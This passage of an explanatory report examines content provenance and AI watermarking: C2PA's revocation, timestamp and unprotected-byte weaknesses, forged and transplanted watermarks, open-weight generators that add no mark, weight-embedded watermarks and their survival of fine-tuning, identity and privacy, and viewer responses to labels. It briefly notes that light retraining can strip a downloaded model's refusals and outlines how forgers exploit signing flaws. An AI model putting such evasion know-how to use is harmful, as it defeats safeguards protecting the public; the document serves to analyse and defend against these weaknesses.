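| Detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers | C2PA's | It may accept a revoked certificate |
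| Agree with the signing software on the timestamp | The Maryland team's | Someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Agree with other validators that use the same version and trust lists | The Maryland team's | Conforming validators contradict each other |
| Detect changes to any byte in the file | The Maryland team's | Signers can leave bytes out of the hash |

The team concluded that C2PA meets none of the five, though the underlying cryptography is sound. In a February 2026 talk, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the same team said C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with a claim's statements evident. The formal models also showed that signer and validator agree on those statements. C2PA fails its own two goals when the validator doesn't check for revocation and a forger either has someone else's key or can get a device to misuse its key. This failure is narrower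 than "none of the five" suggests, but forgers will look for this kind of weakness.

### Revocation and timestamps

C2PA defines a manifest as Valid only if its certificate has not been revoked, but it makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is examining. It forbids validators from downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead.

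The Maryland team argues that the lists would protect privacy much better. This seems right, since downloading a whole list doesn't reveal which certificate a person is checking. Of all the weaknesses, this one looks the easiest to fix relative to the harm it does.

A Content Credentials timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. When researchers altered the timestamp on a sample image, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without a warning.

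An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp should only be able to make a picture look newer than it is. That can still cast doubt on genuine work. If Hana's photograph from Gaza had carried a timestamp from July 2025, someone could have replaced it with one from months later and claimed that he had fabricated the scene after the event. The team suggests putting a timestamp inside the signed statements, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

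### Unprotected bytes, disagreement and expiry

Signers can leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can remove private details later, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location. The Maryland team changed the location in a Pixel photo, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. In a war photograph, the location may be the fact in dispute. The team proposes additional signatures as a better way to handle such removals.

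Validators also disagreed on files other than the Nikon picture, giving conflicting answers about whether a file was valid and whether AI had made it. The team blames several gaps in the rules. Claims in version 2.2 did not state which version of the specification they followed, and validators may ignore malformed fields. C2PA certifies products largely on the companies' own reports, without examining source code. In a dispute over a picture, each side could therefore cite a conforming tool that supports its case.

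Credentials can also expire. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a pilot project. The image validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential could stop working while officials are still required to keep the record.

One benefit of expiry, as McCollum (2026) points out in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, is that it limits how far back anyone could use old credentials to build a profile of a photographer. That matters in a war zone, but a credential that fails for no visible reason is a poor way to protect people, since a reader may suspect tampering.

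C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the analysis. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. The specification therefore still had the optional revocation check, the replaceable timestamp and the unprotected bytes.

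### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A valid credential can mislead without any security flaw, because the signer decides what to leave out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a file's credential omits its AI origin but its watermark reveals it.

In one experiment, researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark to each. They then signed every picture with two different manifests. One truthfully recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The other recorded only that someone had edited it in a photo editor, and left out the field that discloses AI origin. All 500 pictures with the misleading manifest passed the signature check and still carried a detectable watermark.

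Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of the pictures to the public Verify site, which does not check for watermarks. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but showed a human edit and did not mention AI when it carried the misleading one. The only warning was that the researchers' homemade certificate came from an unrecognized issuer, and a certificate from a listed authority would have removed that warning.

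Nemecek and colleagues argue that C2PA's rules permit the omission. C2PA's implementation guidance does call for newly created AI content to have its source declared, but the misleading manifest described an edit.

This contradiction could easily arise by accident. Suppose a platform strips the credential from an AI picture, and someone downloads the picture, brightens it and exports it from an editor that signs its output. The new credential accurately lists the brightening, but the generator's watermark remains in the pixels. A reader who sees only the credential may mistake the picture for a retouched photograph.

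The proposed remedy is to check both marks and compare them. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on 3,500 images: 500 without marks, 500 with only a watermark, 500 with the honest manifest and 2,000 with the misleading one. Of those 2,000, they compressed 500 before signing, cropped 500 and put 500 through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified every image correctly. In the worst case, the detector recovered 90% of the watermark's bits, above the 75% the researchers required.

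The researchers got the perfect score under favorable conditions, because they had added the watermark themselves and had the right detector. A real validator would need a detector for every watermark in use. The check also fails if the watermark is gone, because only the false credential remains. Nemecek and colleagues say this outcome is arguably more dangerous than the contradiction.

The contradiction can help with accountability. The misleading credential is signed, so an investigator who also finds a watermark can ask the signer why the record doesn't mention AI.

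### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal attack" for a deception that makes genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. Many of these attacks exploit how people interpret labels as much as they exploit flaws in the technology.

For example, suppose a photographer publishes a real picture of police beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it uses an AI tool to alter a patch of sky, then reposts the picture. The tool accurately records an AI edit, the platform adds an AI label, and many viewers wrongly conclude that the beating never happened.

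Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show which parts of a picture were edited and, when possible, thumbnails of the earlier versions. In the example above, viewers could then see that only the sky had changed. Young and colleagues also want platforms to let people download the full manifest.

Checking tools can also present fake content as real without an attacker. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tried Google's tools when the company opened its public SynthID site in October. He used a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's chatbot, Gemini, described Grimace as an addition to a real photo of the two men.

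Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported the opposite mistake. Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the pictures were untouched, since an app can apply AI editing without making it obvious. A false AI label could hurt a politician, and some politicians would also have an interest in denying a true one.

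### Showing the public only high-confidence results

To limit such confusion, Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, which would come from a valid C2PA manifest, whether embedded or recovered. Forensic investigators could still get weaker evidence, such as a watermark that leads to no manifest. If a public tool does show weaker evidence, it should clearly separate it from the rest.

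Young and colleagues also worry that some laws will push platforms the other way. Starting in January 2027, California will require large platforms to tell users about provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Young's group fears that this could include unsigned metadata such as Exif.

The proposal would protect genuine pictures from weak accusations, but it would hide some of the most useful results that watermarks have produced so far. The watermark that helped Full Fact expose the fake crowd picture would count as low-confidence evidence, because no signed record came with it. The proposal would also do little against the best forgeries. Buchanan's AI image had a valid manifest from a top-rated app, so a tool that showed only high-confidence results could still have presented it as a photograph.

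A better compromise would be to show the lone watermark but say only that a Google AI tool processed the picture. The evidence can support that claim, but it often doesn't show that the picture is fake.

### Forged watermarks

Young and colleagues rate signed metadata, but not watermarks, as resistant to forgery. A text watermark survives small edits, so a company's mark can remain on text that someone has edited to include a statement its model never generated.

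Writing new text that carries someone else's watermark is harder, but it doesn't necessarily require the secret key. The key makes some words more likely after others, and a forger can learn some of those preferences from a large enough collection of marked text. The ETH Zurich researchers found that SynthID-Text's use of four earlier tokens makes this harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of four. Real writing uses a tiny fraction of these, but a forger would still see most of that fraction rarely or never.

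Image watermarks face a similar threat. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which attackers transplanted watermarks from open-source tools. If a transplanted watermark holds a customer's code, it could lead investigators to a customer who had nothing to do with the picture.

A watermark is also harder to repair than a credential once someone can forge it. Nikon could revoke its certificates, and validators that check for revocation will then reject the forgeries. A company whose watermark key leaks can switch to a new key, but its detector can no longer distinguish the company's earlier output from forgeries.

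### Weighing false marks against missing ones

A false mark does more harm in any single case, but missing marks are far more common. IPTC found manifests in very few published pictures. An investigator who finds no mark can still look for witnesses, original files and account records, as they could before marks existed. A false mark can lead the investigator to end that search early and clear the forger or accuse an innocent person.

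Which problem matters more depends on the case. A victim of blackmail will usually find no mark, so better protection against forgery won't help them much. A student or photographer accused of using AI has far more to fear from a false mark. A court should worry most about a forged camera credential, because a judge may give a cryptographic signature more weight than a witness's memory.

Signing more pictures can make forgery easier. Sean Goedecke argues that C2PA works only if everything is signed, since otherwise a missing credential means little. But signing every photograph would put private keys in many millions of devices, and one weak camera model, like the Z6 III, can be used to make forgeries that look as good as genuine pictures. Stricter vetting could reduce forgery but leave more genuine pictures unsigned. Fstoppers points out that only a few commercial authorities issue signing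 certificates, with no free or cheap option for a photojournalist who wants to sign independent work.

If C2PA has to choose, it should accept more unsigned photographs to get fewer forged signatures. Forgers will concentrate on the pictures that people argue about, so even a very low overall rate of forgery could do serious damage. A freelancer without a certificate can still prove a picture's origin by other means, as Greece Fact Check did for Hana with a reverse image search, as long as people don't treat the missing credential as evidence of a fake.

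## What happens when a model leaves the marks out?

A forger who uses an open-weight model may have no mark to remove, because both kinds of mark can be added by software outside the model. SynthID-Text works in the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a Content Credential comes from the program that exports the finished file. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls both steps, but someone who downloads the model can choose software that adds neither mark.

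*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has a text model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can compute its token probabilities and pick tokens with ordinary random numbers. This produces text with no watermark, without their having to defeat the watermark or know that it exists. Images can also be generated without a watermark. The Stable Diffusion XL images in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues carried one only because the researchers added it.

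Other controls disappear along with the marks. Zhang and colleagues note that a cloud company's refusal rules and terms of service don't apply to a local copy, and that fairly light retraining can weaken or remove a model's own refusals. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama models had more than a billion downloads.

### How many image generators add a mark

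In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for metadata and for watermarks with a public detector, and read each company's documentation and any available code.

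| Kind of generator | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model, such as OpenAI and Google | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that call another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open models running on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) marked at least some of their pictures, and five of those marked only some. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to lose, and eight used watermarks.

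The models' developers are not solely to blame for the low numbers for apps and open models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models powered many of the other systems, had included an open-source watermarking tool with some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find that watermark in many of the apps built on those models. They also ran five models, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion, directly from Hugging Face's model pages and found no mark in any of the pictures.

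These figures are probably too low today. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies didn't disclose, and they ran the tests before Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applied. OpenAI has since added SynthID to its pictures. But the large companies were already the ones adding marks in 2025, so their improvements don't help much with the generators at the bottom of the table.

### Who has to add the mark

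Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that a developer who only publishes weights doesn't have to mark anything under that article. A company that builds a public image app on those weights does, even if the app is free and open source, but ordinary users don't.

The EU's Code of Practice follows Article 50, so it doesn't make a model's developer the provider of every app built on it. Black Forest Labs has signed the code's section on marking, but that doesn't bind the people who download its weights. China's labelling rules also place the duty on companies that provide a generating service. Both sets of rules can therefore cover a public app that uses an open-weight model, but they have little effect on a private copy on a laptop.

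In some cases, it isn't obvious which company the law should treat as the provider. Hugging Face, for example, lets visitors try many models through a small window on each model's page, but it doesn't control those models. Enforcement may also be hard, since only three of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through web and app-store searches came from a company listed in an EU country.

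This arrangement leaves marking to the companies least able to do it. A small app maker has to add its own watermark or, more likely, some cheap metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer the few developers of advanced image models to build in a robust mark before release. Images would then carry a mark unless a company or user deliberately removed it. They suggest that the EU could bring this about by classing the most advanced image models as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties under the AI Act.

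### Putting the watermark into the weights

Stable Signature, a method that Meta and outside researchers published in 2023, is an early attempt to build the watermark into an image generator. It retrains the decoder, the last part of the generator, which produces the pixels. The retrained decoder adds the watermark as it produces the image, so there is no separate marking step for a user to skip.

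Much of the work on text builds on a "green list" watermark, also from 2023. Usually, a secret key and the previous token select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and the software raises the scores of those "green" tokens. At the strength Gloaguen and colleagues tested, this multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green tokens would otherwise appear 25% of the time, they now appear about 71% of the time, so a 200-token passage would contain about 142 of them, compared with 50 in unmarked text. Real passages contain fewer, because at many points the model has only one plausible next token.

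A developer can put this watermark into the weights by training a copy of the model to imitate the marked version, a process called distillation. The copy learns to favour green tokens by itself, so it produces marked text even when run with ordinary software. Another method, GaussMark, takes less computation because it skips the training. It adds small random numbers to some of the weights, and a detector that has those numbers can test whether a text fits them.

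Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for every token. They add a matrix to that layer, built from three smaller steps:

- The first groups contexts by meaning, so that similar passages are treated alike.
- The second uses the group to choose among a fixed set of green lists.
- The third raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list.

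Because similar passages get similar lists, a paraphrase should keep more of the mark. To detect the mark, software calculates how probable each token is under the marked model and under the original, then averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two. A high average suggests the marked model wrote the text. In tests on two models with about seven billion parameters each, the detector found at least 99% of marked passages while flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

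The method has two limits. The developer must keep the original weights private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the added matrix. The method therefore can't be used on any model whose original weights are already public. The score on unmarked text also varies with who or what wrote it, so no single false positive rate holds for all writing, and the result is a poor basis for accusing a particular person.

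### What happens when people adapt the model

People who download a model often change it. They compress it to run on a smaller computer, train it further on a subject they care about (fine-tuning), or merge it with another model by combining their weights. Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into Llama 2, made these kinds of changes, and tested 200-token passages with a detector set to flag 5% of unmarked text. The results for two of the watermarks follow.

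| Change to the model | Distilled green-list mark found | GaussMark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compressing each weight to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression does little damage to a watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, and the watermark fades as a side effect.

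Fine-tuning weakens a watermark most on the subject of the new training. In tests by Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, 2026), fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on that subject and 28–40% on others, using a detector strict enough to flag only 1% of unmarked text. A model adapted for one kind of writing may therefore be hardest to recognize in that kind of writing.

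Most people who make these changes aren't trying to hide anything. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, and Scharff and colleagues tried to make a mark that would survive merging. While training the marked model, they repeatedly blended it with the unmarked original and trained the blend to produce marked text too. After one common type of merge, the detector found on average 25 percentage points more of the marked text than with ordinary distillation, and up to 51 points more. The extra computation was small for a model with eight billion parameters, at about six hours on eight graphics processors instead of four hours on four. Fine-tuning still weakened the mark, although merging two fine-tuned versions recovered some of the loss.

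More thorough training may also help the marks survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, a small, old model, training on about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After fine-tuning on maths, the detector found between 81% and 91% of marked passages, up from 48%. After fine-tuning on web text, the gain was smaller, from 47% to about 60%. They warn that this training would be expensive for a large model and often still not enough.

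A mark in the weights would probably work when people use an open-weight model unchanged or only compress it. It would work much less well when they adapt the model, and not at all when they choose an older model without a mark. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same mark, so it can identify the model but not the user.

### What a reader can infer from a missing mark

Most of the images that people check have no record of their origin. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports a survey by Uravation of 31,734 checks made with an image-checking tool. Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People use such a tool on images they have doubts about, so the figures indicate how often a doubtful image carries a record but don't describe the web as a whole.

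A missing mark should reassure that person less when more pictures are AI-made and when fewer of those carry a mark that a detector can find. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-made and that 60% of those have a detectable mark. The detector finds 180 of them, leaving 120 AI-made pictures and 700 genuine ones. A picture with no detected mark then has a 120/820, or about 15%, chance of being AI-made. If only 20% of the AI-made pictures have a detectable mark, the detector misses 240, and the chance rises to 240/940, or about 26%.

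In general, if a share *p* of pictures is AI-made and a share *d* of those has a detectable mark, the probability that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*),

assuming that the detector never flags a genuine picture. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | AI-made pictures | Share of those with a detectable mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
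| Most AI pictures carry marks | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Few AI pictures carry marks | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| The picture already looked doubtful | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| Anyone faking it would have avoided marks | 30% | 5% | 29% |

The last row matters most in a dispute. Finding no mark lowers the chance that the picture was AI-made only from 30% to 29%, so the check provides almost no information. The right value of *d* is the share of marked pictures among fakes of the kind in dispute, which may be far lower than the share among all AI pictures. The absence of a mark is therefore stronger evidence that a holiday photo is real than that a picture that could win an election or a lawsuit is real.

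Generators that add no mark also limit how reassuring it is to find no mark on a picture. If they make 20% of all AI pictures, *d* can't exceed 80%, even if every mark the other generators add survives. At that limit, if 30% of pictures are AI-made, a picture with no detectable mark would still have about an 8% chance of being AI-made. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a detectable mark on about 98% of AI pictures, which is hard to imagine while people can run models at home that add no mark.

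Judging a picture by its appearance doesn't make up for missing marks. Uravation's tool also uses a picture's appearance to rate how likely it is to be AI-made. Among the images whose own records identified them as AI-generated, only 39.9% scored 70 or higher, the level that Media Innovation describes as a high likelihood.

### Signing genuine footage instead

The alternative is to sign genuine pictures and leave fakes unmarked. This avoids the open-weight problem because it doesn't need the forger's cooperation.

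Broadcasters discussed this approach at a summit on media provenance in Tokyo on October 13, 2026. 小寺 (2026) reported in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* that people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, but that the task now is to sign what is real. One case was Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced AI disinformation during the war.

That broadcaster, Suspilne, has begun a trial of attaching Content Credentials to its own photos and plans to extend it to audio and video. Readers of its website can open a small "cr" mark to see where a picture came from. The credential also uses a separate certificate that identifies Suspilne as the publisher. This makes it more useful for accountability than a credential that names only a camera or an app, because readers know which organization to ask if a signed picture turns out to be false.

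Suspilne needed a lot of help to do this. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's charity, paid for two cameras that can sign pictures and for the services that transfer and process the pictures. The BBC's research department supported the project, an outside engineer advised on it, and SSL.com supplied the certificates for free. Two cameras can cover only a small part of a national broadcaster's work.

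Even rich broadcasters have gaps in their support for Content Credentials. 小寺 reports that not every news source can film with a signing camera, and that specialist news-editing software doesn't support C2PA, although Adobe Premiere does. Storage systems, video servers and encoders need support too, and broadcasters would still have to carry the credential in the broadcast signal to viewers' televisions. The French news agency AFP is working on part of this with the media-software company Dalet and expects to finish a trial system for video in early 2027. 久遠 (2026) reports in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* that an AFP executive also wants watermarks on all content, whether or not AI made it.

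The main objection is that honest people without the equipment fall under suspicion, and this gets worse as more people sign their pictures. Take the same 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-made, and suppose that nobody manages to sign a fake. If 2% of the 700 genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture has about a 30% chance of being AI-made, the same as before. If half of the genuine pictures are signed, the chance rises to 46%. If 90% are signed, it rises to 81%, because only 70 of the 370 unsigned pictures are genuine.

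Those 70 pictures would come disproportionately from people with old phones, freelancers who can't get a certificate, and witnesses who don't want a camera to record where they were. Their pictures haven't changed, but a viewer who reasons correctly from the overall numbers would now disbelieve most of them. Young and colleagues share this worry and ask the industry to keep working on how it displays results and on public education. That is worth doing, but better labels can't remove the problem if the suspicion is statistically justified.

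It is better to judge a missing signature by what the source normally does. Once a broadcaster signs every photo on its own website, an unsigned photo there deserves suspicion, and so does a photo attributed to the broadcaster that no one can find on the site. A missing signature on a passer-by's phone video isn't suspicious, because most passers-by have never signed anything. Newsrooms can also help witnesses by checking their footage and then signing it as publisher. The signature would show only that the newsroom vouches for the video, but viewers could hold the newsroom to account for that judgement, and the witness wouldn't need a camera that signs its footage.

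## Do the marks lead to a responsible person?

Few marks identify a responsible organization as clearly as Suspilne's credentials do. Most identify only a product or the company that makes it, so finding the person who used the product requires other evidence.

| Mark | What it identifies | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | The signer, usually a camera, an app or an AI service | Anyone with a validator |
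| SynthID in a picture or video | The AI tools of Google or a partner company | Anyone, on Google's public site |
| Claude's text watermark | Claude | Anthropic, which has promised a detection service |
| OpenAI's text watermark | OpenAI's models | Researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves |

A mark may not even show what the AI product did. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID result means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of a picture, so an invented scene and a retouched holiday photo can get the same result. SynthID's payload has room for a separate code for every customer, but a code helps an investigator only if the company that assigned it looks it up and shares the customer's name.

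Anthropic has ruled out tracing text to a user through Claude's watermark, which carries no information about the user. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs, but these show only that Claude made or processed the file.

A positive result still reduces the number of companies an investigator has to ask. If a landlord receives a forged reference letter and Claude's watermark is in it, the landlord's lawyer knows to approach Anthropic. Identifying the person who generated the letter then depends on Anthropic's account records.

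### Why C2PA took people's names out

C2PA removed people's identities from version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024. One reason, according to slides from Trust Over IP (2024), a group that works on digital identity, was that the old author field gave no assurance that a person's identity was securely tied to the content.

Privacy was another reason for the removal. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review, reports that C2PA wanted to avoid exposing creators who are marginalized or at risk. The standard's drafters called the removal a "philosophical change". The core standard would now cover how a file was made, and a separate body would deal with who made it.

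That body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), started a month later and has belonged to the Decentralized Identity Foundation since March 2025. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to name a person or an organization to CAWG's specifications.

### How the optional identity layer works

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an extra statement that software can add to a manifest. With it, a person or organization proves control over a digital identity and states their role in making the file. Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes two ways to do this. An organization such as a newspaper can sign the statement with its own certificate. An individual usually needs a go-between, called an identity claims aggregator, which works as follows:

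1. The aggregator collects evidence of who the person is, for instance from social media sites or companies that check identity documents.
2. It verifies each piece of evidence and records when it did so.
3. When the person makes a file with software that supports C2PA, the aggregator issues a credential that links the verified identity to that particular file.

If a person's identity statement weren't linked to one file, a forger could copy it from a genuine picture into a fake one. CAWG's specification treats this as a serious threat because the victim could appear to have published something illegal.

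How useful the name is depends on the evidence behind it. CAWG accepts government documents, professional credentials, social media accounts and digital wallets. A driving licence leads to a legal name, but a social media account may lead only to a nickname. Someone seeking redress would then have to ask the platform who holds the account.

The system suits people who want credit for their work. The Decentralized Identity Foundation reports that Universal Music Group and the Recording Industry Association of America are exploring the use of standard artist identification numbers, which would let record labels attach a recognized artist's identity to a file.

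### The dispute over names

Supporters of verifiable identity argue that knowing which camera or app made a picture isn't enough. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Proving Identity in Provenance* says that audiences often can't tell whether something came from the person who claims it, and that verifiable identity is essential for restoring trust online. C2PA agrees that the identity of the person or organization behind the content is often critically important in news. A named publisher has a reputation to lose if a signed picture turns out to be false.

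The human rights group WITNESS, a C2PA member, supports provenance tools but wants much stronger safeguards. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which the system exposes people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces several of them.

One of these fictional scenarios follows a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software uses CAWG's identity layer to add her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off only in an advanced settings panel, which she has never opened. She then films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom organization abroad,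 intending to stay anonymous but unaware that the file includes her name.

Techdirt blames watermarks in its headline, but the filmmaker's name is in the metadata. If she had posted the clip on social media, the platform would probably have removed her name, a weakness that lets fraudsters escape identification. She sent the original file directly, so her name stayed in it.

Better default settings would solve her problem. C2PA already advises companies to get a creator's consent before their products start collecting data, but as the World Privacy Forum notes, C2PA can't make them do so.

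Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that removing a name doesn't guarantee anonymity when only a handful of people could have made the video. Suppose a human rights organization signs its videos with its own name in safe countries but leaves the name out in a war zone. Both sets carry the signature of the same software, which few people in the war zone use. A hostile government could compare the two sets and work out who was filming.

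WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the standard. In a passage of its harms assessment quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA itself warns that governments issuing digital certificates to every citizen could use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

Supporters of optional names and supporters of compulsory names are mostly thinking of different people. Optional names work well for publishers and musicians, who want others to know what they made, but do little for accountability because people who plan to deceive won't give theirs. Compulsory names would catch careless people who make fakes with their own accounts. But they would also expose honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, while a determined forger could avoid being named by deleting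 the metadata or using an open-weight model.

For AI services, there is a less harmful way to identify careless users. A company that hosts a generator may already know which account made a request, so a court can ask the company for the user's name without every file having to contain it.

### Hiding the name without losing the signature

One compromise is to redact the name, but the manifest usually still shows what kind of statement was removed. C2PA also concedes that redacted information may still be recoverable, for example from an earlier copy of the file.

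Other proposals change how the signature works. Ordinary certificates are easy to trace because the authority that issues one can always recognize it, and anyone can see when two pictures share one. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four alternatives:

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to the same signer? | Can the certificate's issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with the current standard? |
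|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that the signer makes under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures that reveal only chosen facts, such as membership of a news agency | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that a valid certificate exists, without showing it | No | No | Partly, since today's validators can't read the result |

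The last method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data. A viewer could confirm that the picture was unchanged and that a trusted authority had certified the signer, without learning who the signer was. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of the selective signatures.

Google uses one-time certificates for its Pixel 10 phones. They stop strangers from linking a photographer's pictures into a profile, but an issuer can still recognize each certificate it handed out. A court could order the issuer to disclose what it knows, which would depend on the records it keeps. This is sensible in a country with independent courts, but a dictatorship can use the same procedure against dissidents.

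One of Paquin's examples suggests a way around this. A news agency wants viewers to know that a picture came from one of its photographers, but doesn't want to be able to tell which one, in case a government forces it to say. With either of the last two methods, the agency would answer for the picture, and nobody could hand over the photographer's name. This seems the best arrangement for dangerous reporting.

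### Who gets to use the detectors

Anyone with a validator can check a Content Credential, but a watermark's owner usually decides who can check for it.

Google widened access to its AI-content detection during 2026. In June it was planning a detection service for trusted partners (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*). The detection site it opened to the public in October covers four companies' content but does not allow bulk checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Romero adds that the site will "soon" cover Apple's models.

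The ban on bulk checks hinders a forger who wants to test thousands of altered pictures, but not one who needs to test five. It also stops researchers from using the site to measure how many pictures on a platform carry the watermark.

Checking a file can create a record. Google deletes uploaded files once it returns a result, but keeps what Rijo calls a media signature for 24 hours. WITNESS raises a similar concern about Content Credentials because some validators contact an outside server, which can log who checked which file and from where. A reporter checking a leaked photograph may not want any company to know about it.

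Before the site opened, members of the public had to ask Gemini, and its answers could be unreliable. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The homeland security secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) recounts what happened when its reporters asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID:

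- Gemini first replied that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story on that basis.
- Asked again a few hours later, Gemini called the picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID.
- Less than an hour after that, it replied that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture.

Google couldn't reproduce the first result and didn't explain the difference. The Intercept couldn't independently determine whether the first check was a false alarm or the third had missed a real watermark. The second answer may not have involved the detector. A dedicated site removes the chatbot, but outsiders still depend on Google to explain a disputed result.

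Restricting access to the detector is worse for people who face an accusation. If an approved organization reports that an essay carries OpenAI's watermark, the writer can't repeat the test or try it on something they wrote themselves. Disciplinary panels and courts should at least require the score, the length of the text and the detector's measured false positive rate.

### How viewers respond to labels

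Most people will never use a detector, but they will see a label on a post if the platform shows one. Researchers have tested the effects of these labels.

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe AI-generated pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling a post reduced belief in its central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the same post unlabelled. That would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 41st. Willingness to share fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

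Labels work differently on written arguments than on pictures. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw an authorship label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. One possible reason is that a picture is evidence that something happened, so its origin matters, while an argument can be just as convincing whoever wrote it.

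A more revealing test is whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI picture correctly labelled, and a third saw some labels on the wrong pictures.

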